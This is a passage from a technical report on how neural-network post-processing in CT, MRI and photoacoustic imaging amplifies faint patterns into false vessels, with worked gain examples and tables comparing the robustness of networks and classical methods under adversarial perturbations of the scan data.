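Researchers have calculated these patterns for networks that remove random noise from images. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), the output patterns with non-negligible gains showed features of the clean image, while those with gains near zero were noisy and unstructured. In *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024), the patterns with the largest gains were likewise large-scale features of the original image. Neither experiment involved CT streaks or MRI aliasing, so they support this account of medical post-processing only by analogy.

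*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) explains why a good denoiser has few large gains. If every one of n pixels has independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², then

average squared error = average of [‖z − N(z)‖² + 2σ² · tr(J)] − nσ²

tr(J) is the sum of the diagonal entries of J. It equals the sum of the gains if J is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, as it is for the best possible denoiser. Removing a pattern increases the first term, and keeping it increases the second. The error is smallest when the network keeps the few patterns that make up most of the real image and suppresses the many that contain mostly noise.

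### A faint line in noise

Suppose the network's gain is 3 for a certain thin line and 0.2 for unstructured noise. In the initial image, the line is 100 pixels long and 0.02 brighter than its surroundings, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The line is less than half as strong as the noise in each pixel and practically invisible. The network makes the line 0.06 brighter than its surroundings and reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01. The line is now six times as strong as the noise and looks like a vessel.

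Gains like these can result from ordinary training. Burger and Kabri (2023), in *Learned Regularization for Inverse Problems*, analyse a simple linear model in which the method multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, chosen to minimize the average squared error. Applied to an initial reconstruction, the best multiplier is

g = aΠ / (a²Π + Δ)

A pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, so a line of 100 pixels, each with brightness 0.05, has strength 0.5. The number a is the fraction of a pattern's true strength that survives in the initial image. Π is the average squared strength of the pattern across patients, and Δ is the variance of the noise in the pattern.

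Suppose lines in this place typically have strength 0.5, and the initial image shows them at 0.3 times their true strength. With noise of 0.05, the best multiplier is 0.3 × 0.25 / (0.09 × 0.25 + 0.0025) = 3. If unstructured patterns keep their full strength in the initial image but typically have a strength of only 0.025 in real anatomy, their best multiplier is 0.000625 / (0.000625 + 0.0025) = 0.2. The network magnifies the line because the formula had weakened it and because real patients often have such lines.

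If the patient has a vessel there, its true brightness is about 0.067, and the network's 0.06 is much closer to that than the 0.02 in the initial image. If a perturbation added the same 0.02 to the initial image of a patient without a vessel, the network would receive the same input and produce the same line. The perturbation's total strength would be only 0.2, less than a hundredth of the 25.6 for the noise in an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

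Noise can also form the line by chance. The noise has a component along the line pattern, typically of strength 0.05, and the network triples that component too. The line is therefore four times as strong as the typical noise in its pattern both before and after processing. Processing makes the line much easier to see without changing the evidence that it is real. At any one position, noise reaches four times its typical strength in about one in 32,000 cases. The image has about 262,000 positions, so for a single orientation noise should reach this level at around eight of them, many of which overlap. This estimate assumes independent noise in every pixel, which is only roughly true of real scans.

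People build such networks because this gain can be useful. In photoacoustic imaging, laser pulses heat the blood slightly and make it give off ultrasound. *Deep Learning-Based Photoacoustic Imaging of Vascular Network Through Thick Porous Media* (2021) reports that a U-Net recovered vessels hidden by noise, with sharp outlines and a clean background. In *Compensating for visibility artefacts in photoacoustic imaging with a deep learning approach* (2020), standard reconstructions from simulated data lacked structures that ran steeply towards the probe, because much of their ultrasound missed the detectors. A network restored most of these structures but left a few incomplete and made errors on the smallest branches.

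### Why the gain is highest when the input is ambiguous

In a linear model the gain is the same for every input, but in a network it depends on what else is in the image. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) uses a formula that shows how. Suppose a denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind its input, weighted by their probability. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each pixel, its derivative is

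J = Cov(x | z) / σ²

The covariance measures how much those possible clean images differ from one another. If they differ only in whether a certain vessel is present, and it is present with probability p, the gain for the vessel pattern is p(1 − p)a²/σ², where a is now the vessel's total strength. For a vessel four times as strong as the noise in its pattern, the gain is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 0.16 when p is 0.99 or 0.01.

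The network is therefore most sensitive when its input leaves most doubt about whether the vessel is present. In this example, an extra trace of strength 1.1σ raises the output from 10% to 90% of the full vessel. Spread over 100 pixels, that trace is only about a tenth of the noise in each pixel. Outside this range the network responds much less, because the input already makes the vessel's absence or presence nearly certain. The leading patterns of J therefore show the changes that a small perturbation can most easily cause.

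The multipliers also depend on the noise in the training images. In the linear example, training with a quarter of the noise would raise the multiplier for the line only slightly, to 3.3, but would raise the one for unstructured patterns from 0.2 to 0.8. A scan with the original noise of 0.05 would then have noise of 0.04 after processing, instead of 0.01.

In *Sparse aNETT for Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Learning*, Obmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) saw a similar effect in simulated CT. When they added 5 per cent noise to the readings, their post-processing network left noise-like structure in areas that should have been nearly uniform. They suspected this was because the part of the network that removes artefacts had never been trained on noisy readings, and warned that training on one type of noise would probably not protect against another.

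The opposite mismatch, training on stronger noise than the input contains, causes blur. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) examined a transformer trained only on strong noise. On an image with a fifth as much noise, the standard version had diffuse filters and smoothed away detail.

### Why vessels are a likely result

Thin, branching, high-contrast structures such as blood vessels meet the conditions for a high gain better than most anatomy does. A vessel much brighter than its surroundings adds a lot to the training loss if the network misses it. Because the vessel is thin, the initial reconstruction often blurs or weakens it, so the network has to amplify what is left. Noise and streaks also tend to break up into short, thin pieces that resemble vessel fragments. Small vessels branch differently in every patient, so an extra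 one rarely looks out of place.

The choice of training images can make this worse. In *Model based learning for accelerated, limited-view 3D photoacoustic tomography*, Hauptmann, Lucka and colleagues (2017) trained an unrolled network on 1,024 volumes that showed only vessels from lung CT scans on an empty background. The network failed to remove noise-like artefacts from photoacoustic data of a human palm. They concluded that it treated all structures as important and enhanced them equally.

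They then added a faint random background to the simulated tissue, up to a tenth of the maximum brightness, but kept the clean vessels as targets. After this training, the network suppressed the background much better and showed fine details that had not been visible before. This was an unrolled network, but a post-processing network also learns from its training pairs which faint patterns to keep and which to remove.

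*Restoring Connectivity in Vascular Segmentations using a Learned Post-Processing Model* (Carneiro-Esteves, Vacavant and Merveille, 2024) shows how a false vessel can grow from noise. The study used segmentation masks, which mark every pixel as vessel or background and often show a continuous vessel as separate pieces. The researchers cut artificial gaps into complete vessel trees and trained a residual U-Net to close them, then applied it several times in succession to close long gaps gradually.

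On retinal images the network, which was trained to restore continuity, closed most of the gaps but also made some false connections. These often occurred where fragments of noise lay near a vessel and the network used them to create realistic vessels. Training on larger gaps helps a network bridge long breaks but also increases the risk of false connections. The experiment did not involve an adversary or grey-scale reconstruction, so it does not show that a small perturbation of a scan would have the same effect.

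Such changes barely affect overall scores. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct mask and is 1 for a perfect match. In one retinal test, it rose only from 0.758 to 0.768, while the relative error in the number of separate pieces fell from 98.5 to 6.6. In three-dimensional brain angiograms that another U-Net had segmented, the Dice score fell from 0.756 to 0.740. Carneiro-Esteves and colleagues attribute this drop to false connections between artefacts that happened to line up.

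Applying a network repeatedly can also compound its gains. A gain of 1.1 per round becomes 2.6 after ten rounds if nothing counteracts it. *Regularizing Instabilities in Image Reconstruction Arising from Learned Denoisers* (Nayak, 2022) reports a brain image reconstructed from simulated CT data with ordinary noise, using 100 rounds that each combined data-fitting steps with a ready-made denoising network. The final image looked well recovered but contained features that were absent from the true image. An image from an earlier round lacked these false features but was of poor quality. Ordinary noise was enough to produce false detail even though this method, unlike plain post-processing, fitted the image to the data in every round.

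### Tests on images of blood vessels

The most direct tests of false vessels come from optical coherence tomography angiography, which uses light to map blood flow in the retina. In *Enhanced Visualization of Retinal Microvasculature in Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography Imaging*, a learned denoiser created "pseudo-vessels" or removed capillaries in ten eyes (8.9 per cent), where the original image had local signal loss or a build-up of noise. The artefacts were all confined to small areas, and the study recommends reading the denoised image alongside the original.

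In *Reconstruction of high-resolution 6×6-mm OCT angiograms using deep learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020) tested their network for false vessels. The network sharpens wide retinal scans, and learned to do so from denser scans of the central area. The team filtered the noise out of ten good angiograms of healthy eyes, then added different amounts of random noise to produce 2,000 versions. They measured the network's output in a small circle at the centre of the retina, where a healthy eye has no vessels.

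The network created no false flow signal as long as the noise intensity, the average squared pixel value in the circle, stayed below 500. Noise intensity in Gao and colleagues' real scans averaged 147 for the small field of view and 93 for the wide one. They describe the limit as far above these averages, but because the measure is squared, it corresponds to noise only about twice as strong as in an average scan. The real scans also varied widely, with standard deviations of 146 and 159, so some eyes may come close to the limit or exceed it.

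Gao and colleagues also argued that false vessels should not appear elsewhere in the retina, because the noise between capillaries is similar to that in the centre. This is less certain because the study of vessel masks found false connections where noise lay close to real vessels. Independent random noise is also a milder test than the local build-ups of noise that preceded pseudo-vessels in the other retinal study. The two results are compatible if evenly spread noise rarely produces a false vessel and concentrated noise sometimes does.

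Gao and colleagues also note that their network might add central vessel patterns to the outer retina, or remove patterns found only there, because its high-resolution training scans covered only the central retina. They had no high-resolution scans of the outer retina to check this against.

A classical method can also strengthen vessel-like patterns in noise. The Frangi filter, a fixed formula that enhances tube-like shapes, raised the average noise intensity in the small-field scans from 164 to 261, and the researchers warned that it might produce false flow. The neural network reduced the average to about 6 and separated vessels from noise much better in these scans.

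None of these retinal experiments included a search for a harmful perturbation, and the adversarial evidence concerns other structures and methods. Gandikota and colleagues changed the appearance of lung nodules in CT, and *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) used invisible perturbations to insert false structures into MRI images made by networks that include a model of the scanner. It is reasonable to infer that a similar search could make a plain post-processing network draw a false vessel, but these experiments do not demonstrate it.

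### Details that the data contradict

When a network strengthens a faint pattern, for example by raising a line's value from 0.02 in the initial image to 0.06, the image may no longer match the scan's measurements. Plain post-processing never checks for this mismatch. Bhadra and colleagues found errors in both the measured and the null-space parts of their U-Net images.

In *Data Consistent Artifact Reduction for Limited Angle Tomography with Deep Learning Prior* (2019), a U-Net produced dark holes in CT images that did not match the measured data, even though those data contained no noise. Constraining the images to fit the data improved them. *Assessment of resolution and noise in magnetic resonance images* describes a similar contrast in a brain scan four times faster than normal. A U-Net misrepresented anatomy and hid specific features, while an unrolled network showed no similar errors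 there. One brain image cannot establish a general difference, and the two networks also differed in ways other than how they used the data.

Obmann and colleagues simulated CT scans with 60 angles and trained on 4,267 images from seven patients. They then inserted a bright disc, which any method should reconstruct easily, into a test image from another patient. The initial image, made by filtered back-projection, showed the disc well, but the post-processing network added dark spots close to it and changed the surrounding area in ways that did not fit the data. Their method, sparse aNETT, did not have these problems. It uses a trained network to score candidate images but also requires them to fit the data.

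The paper calls this test an adversarial attack, but the researchers inserted the disc by hand and did not search for the most damaging shape. The disc was part of the simulated patient rather than an error in the readings, so the test measures the response to unfamiliar anatomy. The paper gives no error figures for the test. Post-processing and sparse aNETT gave visually identical results on the original image, which had no disc or noise, so the lack of a data check made a visible difference only when the image departed from the training set.

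Hauptmann and colleagues provide figures for a comparable test in photoacoustic imaging. They compared a post-processing U-Net, an unrolled network with five steps and TV minimization on a simulated tumour with features absent from the training data. Both networks had trained only on vessels. The researchers measured the error relative to the size of the true image, after adjusting overall brightness and contrast to give each method its best result:

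| Method | Relative error on the tumour phantom |
|---|---|
| Post-processing U-Net | 0.6584 |
| Unrolled network, 5 steps | 0.4925 |
| TV minimization, 20 steps | 0.4749 |

The U-Net's error was 39 per cent larger than TV's, but on simulated vessels like those in the training set, TV had needed about 50 steps to match the U-Net. The 39 per cent figure comes from a single phantom and does not distinguish false vessels from missing parts of the tumour. The unrolled network used the measured data at every step and came close to TV, but it too produced vessels resembling those in its training set. Hauptmann and colleagues suggest that its learned filters may have acted as a built-in assumption about what vessels look like.

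## Why the damage grows with the size of the perturbation

For any reconstruction method, a larger perturbation budget allows at least as much damage as a smaller one. Let D(ε) be the largest change in the image that a perturbation within budget ε can cause.

A budget of 2 allows every perturbation that a budget of 1 allows, plus larger ones, so D(2) is at least as large as D(1). Raj and colleagues build their robustness score in the same way. For each test image, they take the largest squared distance between the reconstruction and the true image that a perturbation within the budget can cause, then average over the images. At ε = 0 their score equals the ordinary error on clean data, while D is zero, but neither can fall as ε grows.

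The argument applies only to the true worst case. Doubling one particular perturbation can reduce the damage, for example if the stronger pattern looks so much like a streak that the network removes it. A search may also find less damage when larger perturbations are allowed, because it can miss the worst perturbation. The argument also doesn't establish how fast D grows, so D could stay flat over a range of sizes and then jump.

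### Proportional growth, and where it ends

The local derivative determines how fast the damage grows. While a network is nearly linear, doubling the perturbation roughly doubles the change in the output. For post-processing, a perturbation δ changes the output by about JBδ, where B is the fixed formula applied before the network and J is the network's derivative. If s is the largest factor by which the two stages together amplify a perturbation, D(ε) is about sε for small ε.

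For larger perturbations, the Lipschitz constant L sets a ceiling:

D(ε) ≤ Lε

Suppose the input moves from y to y + δ in a thousand equal steps. Each step changes the image by at most L times the length of the step, so the total change is at most L times the length of δ. The damage can grow faster along the way if the perturbation leads into a region where the network has higher gains, but it can never exceed Lε. The error bound for TV that Genzel and colleagues use as a benchmark is also linear in ε.

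Filtered back-projection is linear everywhere, so its D(ε) is exactly proportional to ε, with the same factor for every patient. A network can behave quite differently for a single detail. Take the ideal denoiser described earlier and a vessel four times as strong as the noise in its pattern. Suppose the input makes the vessel's presence only 1 per cent likely, and a perturbation then adds a trace of the vessel. With σ for the noise in the pattern, the output changes as follows:

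| Trace added to the input | Change in the drawn vessel | Magnification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.24σ | 0.5 |
| 1σ | 1.4σ | 1.4 |
| 2σ | 3.8σ | 1.9 |
| 4σ | 4.0σ | 1.0 |

The denoiser hardly responds to perturbations below 0.5σ. The vessel appears between 0.5σ and 2σ, and stronger perturbations barely change it because it is already at full strength. This one detail therefore does not grow in proportion to the perturbation at either end of the range. A whole image contains many patterns that appear at different perturbation strengths, so the total error can grow much more smoothly than the error from any one of them.

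Some networks also cap the error in each pixel. DAGAN, an MRI post-processing network, clips pixel values to a fixed range in its last step, so the error in a pixel stops growing once its value reaches the limit.

### Chest CT at three budgets

The CT experiments that Gandikota and colleagues first presented at a conference in July 2023 remain a useful measurement of how fast the damage grows. They took the first 100 test images of LoDoPaB-CT, a public set of chest scans with simulated low-dose readings, and limited the perturbations to 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent of the data range. For every image and method, they ran the 20-step search from five random starts and kept the worst result. All the networks had been trained on noisy readings.

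The post-processing U-Net scored 35.47 dB without a perturbation, and 18.39, 12.18 and 7.38 dB at the three perturbation budgets, from smallest to largest. Filtered back-projection alone scored 30.37 dB without a perturbation, and 25.18, 18.68 and 13.02 dB at the same budgets. The network was about 5 dB better on clean data but nearly 7 dB worse at the smallest budget.

Decibels are logarithmic, which makes the pattern of growth hard to see. Converted to typical error as a share of the image range, the results for all six methods are:

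| Method | No perturbation | 1% budget | 2.5% budget | 5% budget | Largest magnification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 15.03 |
| TV minimization | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 16.52 |
| Learned gradient descent (unrolled) | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 30.48 |
| iRadonMap (fully learned) | 0.020 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 43.80 |
| Post-processing U-Net | 0.017 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 46.71 |
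| Learned primal-dual (unrolled) | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 143.39 |

A reconstruction with an error of 0.43 preserves very little of the image. A plain mid-grey square would have a lower error, 0.29, if the image's pixel values were spread evenly over their range.

When the perturbation budget increased fivefold, from its smallest value to its largest, the U-Net's error grew by a factor of 3.6 and that of filtered back-projection by a factor of 4.1. Filtered back-projection is exactly linear, so the method itself can't explain why its error grew less than fivefold. Part of the difference comes from the error of 0.030 present before any perturbation. The rest comes from the search, which used a smaller share of the budget as the budget grew. If every reading had changed by the full 5 per cent, the PSNR between clean and perturbed readings would have been 26.0 dB. It was 26.9 dB for filtered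 back-projection and 27.4 dB for the U-Net, which correspond to typical changes of about 4.5 and 4.3 per cent.

One can correct for both effects by subtracting the squared clean error and dividing by the change actually made to the readings. For filtered back-projection, the added error per unit of change is then 4.7, 4.7 and 4.9 at the three budgets, which is constant apart from rounding and averaging. For the U-Net it is 12.3, 10.7 and 10.0. The network's damage therefore grows nearly in proportion, with a slight bend at the larger budgets. (These ratios compare shares of two different ranges, so they are not on the same scale as the magnifications in the table.)

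The error of learned primal-dual, an unrolled network that corrects both the image and the readings, is much further from proportional to the perturbation budget. It was already 0.34 at the smallest budget and grew only 2.9 times when the budget increased fivefold.

### One perturbation for every patient

Gandikota and colleagues also searched for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes to the readings that damages every image. They optimized it on 100 images for 500 rounds. With this perturbation, the U-Net fell to 17.96, 9.93 and 4.49 dB, and filtered back-projection to 22.87, 15.73 and 9.87 dB.

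Both methods did worse under the shared perturbation than under perturbations made for each image separately, as did the other four methods at every budget. The shared perturbation stayed within the budget, so the separate searches must have missed the true worst cases. They maximized the distance from the clean reconstruction rather than from the true image, but the U-Net's clean error of 0.017 is far too small to explain the gap between errors of 0.43 and 0.60. The most likely explanation is that 20 steps were too few.

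The longer search also makes the error grow more nearly in proportion to the perturbation budget. The U-Net's errors become 0.13, 0.32 and 0.60, a ratio of 1 : 2.5 : 4.7, while the budgets are in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 5. Much of the levelling-off in the earlier figures therefore came from the search rather than the network. Learned primal-dual's errors still level off, at 0.44, 0.95 and 1.5. Errors can exceed 1 because the output can leave the normal range of pixel values.

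The perturbation worked almost as well on 100 images not used in the optimization, where the U-Net fell from 35.67 dB to 18.59, 10.43 and 4.95 dB. This is expected for filtered back-projection, which is linear and so adds the same pattern to every patient's image. For the U-Net, it suggests that the patterns with high gain are similar from one chest to the next. A constant scanner fault could in principle add such a pattern to every patient's readings, but the experiment gives no evidence that real faults do.

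Applying one method's perturbations to another helps to separate the error in the initial image from the error the U-Net adds. At the 2.5 per cent budget, the perturbations found for filtered back-projection gave an error of 0.12 in the initial image, which the U-Net raised to 0.16. The perturbations found for the U-Net gave a smaller initial error of 0.08, but the network tripled it to 0.25. The perturbations that most harm the U-Net's output are therefore not the ones that cause the largest error in its input.

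### Why the measured magnifications are only lower bounds

Gandikota and colleagues calculated magnification by dividing the change in the image by the change in the readings. They ran 1,500 trials for each method, using 100 images, three perturbation budgets and five random starts. The largest magnification was 15.03 for filtered back-projection, 46.71 for the U-Net and 143.39 for learned primal-dual. Each value is only a lower bound on that method's L, because another patient or perturbation might give a higher one.

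The universal perturbation shows that the searches missed worse cases, so even the figure for filtered back-projection is probably too low. For a linear formula, no search is needed, because L is the largest singular value of B.

The searches also looked for the most damage under a separate cap on each reading, rather than the largest ratio of damage to the perturbation's overall length. That cap favours changing all the readings at once, but a change to a small group of readings might do less total damage and still have a higher ratio.

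The same mismatch makes the figures hard to compare between scans. In a second test with 200 projections, the bound roughly doubled, to 29.69 for filtered back-projection and 97.56 for the U-Net. Much of the rise for these two methods probably comes from having fewer readings. A perturbation with the same cap on each reading is then shorter overall, so similar damage gives a larger ratio. The paper attributes the general rise to the harder reconstruction problem, but the damage to these two methods at a given budget did not increase. At 1 per cent, for instance, the U-Net scored 19.37 dB, compared with 18.39 in the first test. iRadonMap did suffer more damage at the two larger budgets, falling to 9.40 and 5.39 dB, compared with 10.85 and 6.24 in the first test. The bound for learned primal-dual fell from 143.39 to 108.48, which may mean only that its second search was less successful.

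A direct search for the steepest region of a network can stall. *LipsAM* (2026) compared searched and calculated Lipschitz bounds for networks that process sound, and for some of the networks the search stayed at 1, below the calculated bound. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they are exactly linear within each of many regions of possible inputs. A small move within a region doesn't change the gain, so it gives the search no direction to follow. A search that maximizes the change in the output, as in the CT tests, doesn't stall in this way, but it can still settle on a local maximum.

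Upper bounds, by contrast, can be too high. A network can be built so that L cannot exceed a chosen value, but its true L may be well below that value. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) did this for image reconstruction, using as a reference the constant of Tikhonov regularization, a classical method, at its best setting. A network whose limit was three times that reference performed quite well, although Tikhonov regularization was unstable when its own constant was that high. The paper's explanation is that the limit "need not be tight". For most trained networks, then, the true L lies between the value found by search, which is too low, and the calculated upper bound, which is too high.

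The gain also varies widely between patients. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) perturbed images, simulated their scans and measured how much the reconstructions changed. For DAGAN, the magnification ranged from 1.49 to 12.07 over 14,866 pairs of MRI images. For Ell-50, a CT post-processing network trained only on pictures of ellipses, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, so the network shrank every perturbation. These figures compare the change in the reconstruction with the change in the original image. They are not comparable with the 46.71 for the CT U-Net, which compares the change in an image with the change in the readings.

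Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, measured the local magnification with random noise instead of a search. On 5,000 brain images, those with higher magnification tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.85 for AUTOMAP with 5 per cent noise. For post-processing U-Nets it was 0.71 in MRI denoising and 0.77 in CT with few angles. AUTOMAP's correlation fell to 0.44 on knee images, which were absent from its training set. Some images had a low magnification and a large error, so a stable output can still be wrong, as with the missing cyst.

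### Rising perturbations on MRI networks

Error figures measure how much an image has changed but not what a radiologist would see in it. Antun and colleagues examined the visible changes in a study of six networks, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in *PNAS* in 2020. They ran two main tests. In one, they searched for a tiny perturbation with a large effect. In the other, they inserted small but clearly visible card symbols or letters and checked whether these survived reconstruction. A dash means the main article gives no result for that test.

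| Network | Type | Data kept | Tiny worst-case perturbation | Inserted symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Unrolled | 33% | Highly unstable | Preserved |
| AUTOMAP | Fully learned | 60% | Highly unstable | Preserved |
| MRI-VN | Unrolled | 15% | Highly unstable | Partly lost |
| Med-50 | Post-processing (CT) | 50 angles | Moderately unstable | – |
| DAGAN | Post-processing (MRI) | 20% | – | Badly blurred |
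| Ell-50 | Post-processing (CT) | 50 angles | – | Lost |

The trade-off between recovering fine detail and limiting magnification appeared in actual networks. Those that were very stable in one test tended to fail the other. Deep MRI reproduced symbols that its training set did not contain, but changed drastically under tiny perturbations. Ell-50 lost every symbol, which is consistent with its magnification of less than 1.

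To show how the damage develops, Antun and colleagues tested Deep MRI on a heart image with three perturbations of increasing size. They used a search that favors large changes in the output and penalizes large perturbations, and they kept the perturbations it had reached after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. All three were almost invisible in the image.

The smallest perturbation added false features to the reconstruction that the team judged hard to dismiss as unphysical. The largest made the image almost unrecognisable, so a clinician would reject it. Even the largest perturbation did not affect a classical method based on sparse images.

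The series is a limited measure of how damage grows with perturbation size because each perturbation is a stage of one search, not the worst of its size. Genzel and colleagues argue for a fixed budget because it gives precise control over the noise level. The study that produced the series also reports these results as images without error values, and no panel of radiologists judged whether the false features were convincing.

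In a further test, the researchers added random noise to the smallest perturbation, at a quarter of its size, and the same artefact appeared. They concluded that a whole ball of perturbations around the original causes the failure. The preprint had left open whether such failures are rare, while the journal version calls them "not necessarily rare events". A ball has a probability above zero, but that probability could still be tiny in a space with so many dimensions, so this test alone cannot show how often patients would be affected.

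The damage developed differently in AUTOMAP. The team placed a faint heart symbol in the brain image as a marker and added four perturbations of increasing size to the network's input. The heart faded away as the perturbations grew, while the classical method preserved it. Both the perturbations and the damage looked like white noise, which is common in MRI, so a reader might take the result for an ordinary noisy scan and not suspect that a detail was missing.

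Med-50 is the closest of the four perturbed networks to this report's main subject. It has the same design as Ell-50 but was trained on real CT images from the Mayo Clinic. Antun and colleagues ran the search until it converged and found severe artefacts, but called the network only "moderately unstable" compared with the three MRI networks. CT is also a less stable problem to invert than MRI, which counts in the network's favour.

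But that ranking is weak evidence that post-processing is safer. The penalty on the perturbation's size had a weight of 20 for Med-50, 0.001 for Deep MRI and 1 for MRI-VN, and the images had different value ranges, so the searches were not equally strong. For CT, the team also found the settings hard to tune and replaced part of the exact calculation of the search direction with filtered back-projection. In the later CT tests, which treated all methods alike, the post-processing U-Net was more sensitive than one unrolled network and less sensitive than the other.

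Antun and colleagues also tested networks on more measurements per image than they were trained on. Images from Ell-50, Med-50 and DAGAN got worse. MRI-VN stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved with more data, as a classical method would. Scanning from more angles leaves fewer streaks in the initial reconstruction, but a post-processing network has learned to correct a particular pattern of streaks, so its error can increase even when its input improves.

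### Larger errors are not always more dangerous

In the Deep MRI series, the reconstruction closest to the true image was the most likely of the three to mislead readers, which shows why total error is a poor measure of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that readers reject 99 of every 100 severely corrupted images but only 5 of every 100 images with a single false vessel. If each corrupted image they accept causes 10 units of harm and each false-vessel image they accept causes 1, then 100 corrupted images cause 10 units of harm in total, while 100 false-vessel images cause 95.

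Granstedt and colleagues make the same distinction by placing errors on two axes, impact on the task and plausibility. In their diagram, which illustrates an argument and contains no measurements, an AI-based device makes fewer harmful errors than a conventional one but could still lead to worse patient outcomes, because its errors are plausible enough to get past the usual safeguards. Clinicians know how conventional methods fail and can adapt. For example, a radiologist can turn off a smoothing option that seems to have blurred a lesion.

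Larger errors can still look plausible. As AUTOMAP's errors grew, they hid more of the marker but still looked like ordinary noise. How obvious an error becomes depends on what kind of pattern the network magnifies.

An untargeted search is also a poor way to find deceptive images. It maximizes the total change, and disturbing the whole image usually changes it more than adding one well-formed vessel. At the 5 per cent budget in the CT tests, it therefore found badly corrupted images. The worst outcome under a larger budget is still at least as harmful as under a smaller one, because the larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. This holds even when counting only images that a radiologist would accept. To find such an outcome, the search has to target it. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, a search for one chosen false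 line succeeded with perturbations too small to see in the zero-filled image.

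## Whether trained networks are less stable than classical methods

In the chest CT tests, all four networks were more accurate than TV minimization on clean data but less accurate at every perturbation budget. In other experiments, some networks withstood worst-case perturbations at least as well as TV minimization. In 2024, Heckel and colleagues saw no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive than classical methods.

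### What classical methods guarantee

Classical methods differ a good deal in how stable they provably are. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, start with Tikhonov regularization, which picks the image that minimizes

½‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖²

The weight λ sets how strongly the method prefers small pixel values to a close fit. A change in the readings can alter the image by at most this factor:

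largest value of √σ / (σ + 2λ)

Here σ is the squared strength with which the scanner measures a pattern, and the maximum is over all the patterns it measures. For any scanner, the factor is at most 1/(2√(2λ)), which is 5 for λ = 0.005 and 2.5 for λ = 0.02. A larger λ lowers this bound but also removes more of the weakly measured detail. The method keeps a fraction σ/(σ + 2λ) of each pattern, so a pattern with σ = 0.01 keeps half its strength when λ = 0.005 and a fifth when λ = 0.02.

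TV belongs to a different family of methods, which look for images that a few non-zero numbers can describe. The known proof that this family is stable requires what del Aguila Pla and colleagues call "rather strict conditions" on the scanner. Roughly, A must nearly preserve the length of every image of this simple kind. Without such conditions, a method in this family may have more than one answer. For example, if it minimizes the sum of the absolute pixel values, then (3, 5), (4, 4) and (8, 0) are tied, because they all fit the two-pixel scanner's reading of 8 and all have a sum of 8. A real scanner may not meet the conditions, so we need experiments to find out how stable TV is in practice.

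### Networks that matched TV

Genzel and colleagues ran the most extensive such experiment. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for worst-case input perturbations for both the networks and TV. A TV reconstruction has no formula to differentiate, so they wrote out the steps of the algorithm that computes it and backpropagated through them, as one does with a network.

They used five tasks:

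- one-dimensional signals made of flat steps, with 256 values and 100 random measurements
- handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with 300 random measurements
- simulated MRI of random ellipses, with 17 per cent of k-space along 40 radial lines
- simulated CT of random ellipses, from 60 angles
- MRI of real knees from fastMRI, with 17 per cent of k-space along 50 radial lines

The paper gives perturbation sizes as a percentage of the length of the clean data. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the length of the true image, for TV and two of the network designs. The averages cover 50 test images, or 30 for the knee images. The paper gives no such averages for CT.

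| Task | Worst-case perturbation | TV | Post-processing U-Net | Unrolled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step signals | 0% | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| | 1% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| | 6% | 17.2 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Digits | 0% | 15.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| | 1% | 20.5 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| | 10% | 50.9 | 25.1 | 18.1 |
| Ellipses, MRI | 0% | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| | 1% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| | 8% | 20.7 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Knees, MRI | 0% | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
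| | 1% | 10.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| | 2.5% | 13.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

In every scenario, at least one network was at least as robust as TV. In these four tasks, the unrolled network had a lower error than TV at every perturbation of 1 per cent or more. The post-processing U-Net was clearly better than TV on digits and knees, but slightly worse on step signals at every perturbation size and on ellipses until the perturbation reached 8 per cent. Step signals and ellipses suit TV because they consist of flat or nearly flat regions with sharp edges. Even on these two tasks, the U-Net's error grew no faster overall than TV's. On ellipses, it rose by 17.5 points between no perturbation and 8 per cent, while TV's rose by 20.3.

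In the same experiments, random noise of 8 per cent gave errors on ellipses of 5.5 per cent for TV, about a quarter of its worst-case error, and 3.7 per cent for the U-Net, about a fifth. A large gap between random-noise and worst-case errors is therefore not specific to neural networks.

There is much less evidence for CT, because the search for perturbations took a lot of computation. Genzel and colleagues show TV and U-Net reconstructions of one ellipse image. The U-Net's errors were almost imperceptible for perturbations of up to 1 per cent, but false ellipses appeared at 2 per cent. The search ran for 500 steps for the U-Net and only 15 for TV, so it may well have missed perturbations that cause larger errors in TV.

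### False ellipses and false vessels

Genzel and colleagues concluded that the false ellipses were real features of the corrupted data rather than products of the network. In the CT example, the ellipses were already visible in the filtered back-projection. In the MRI example, TV produced the same ellipses from the data perturbed for the unrolled network. Perturbations made for TV did not have a comparable effect on the networks.

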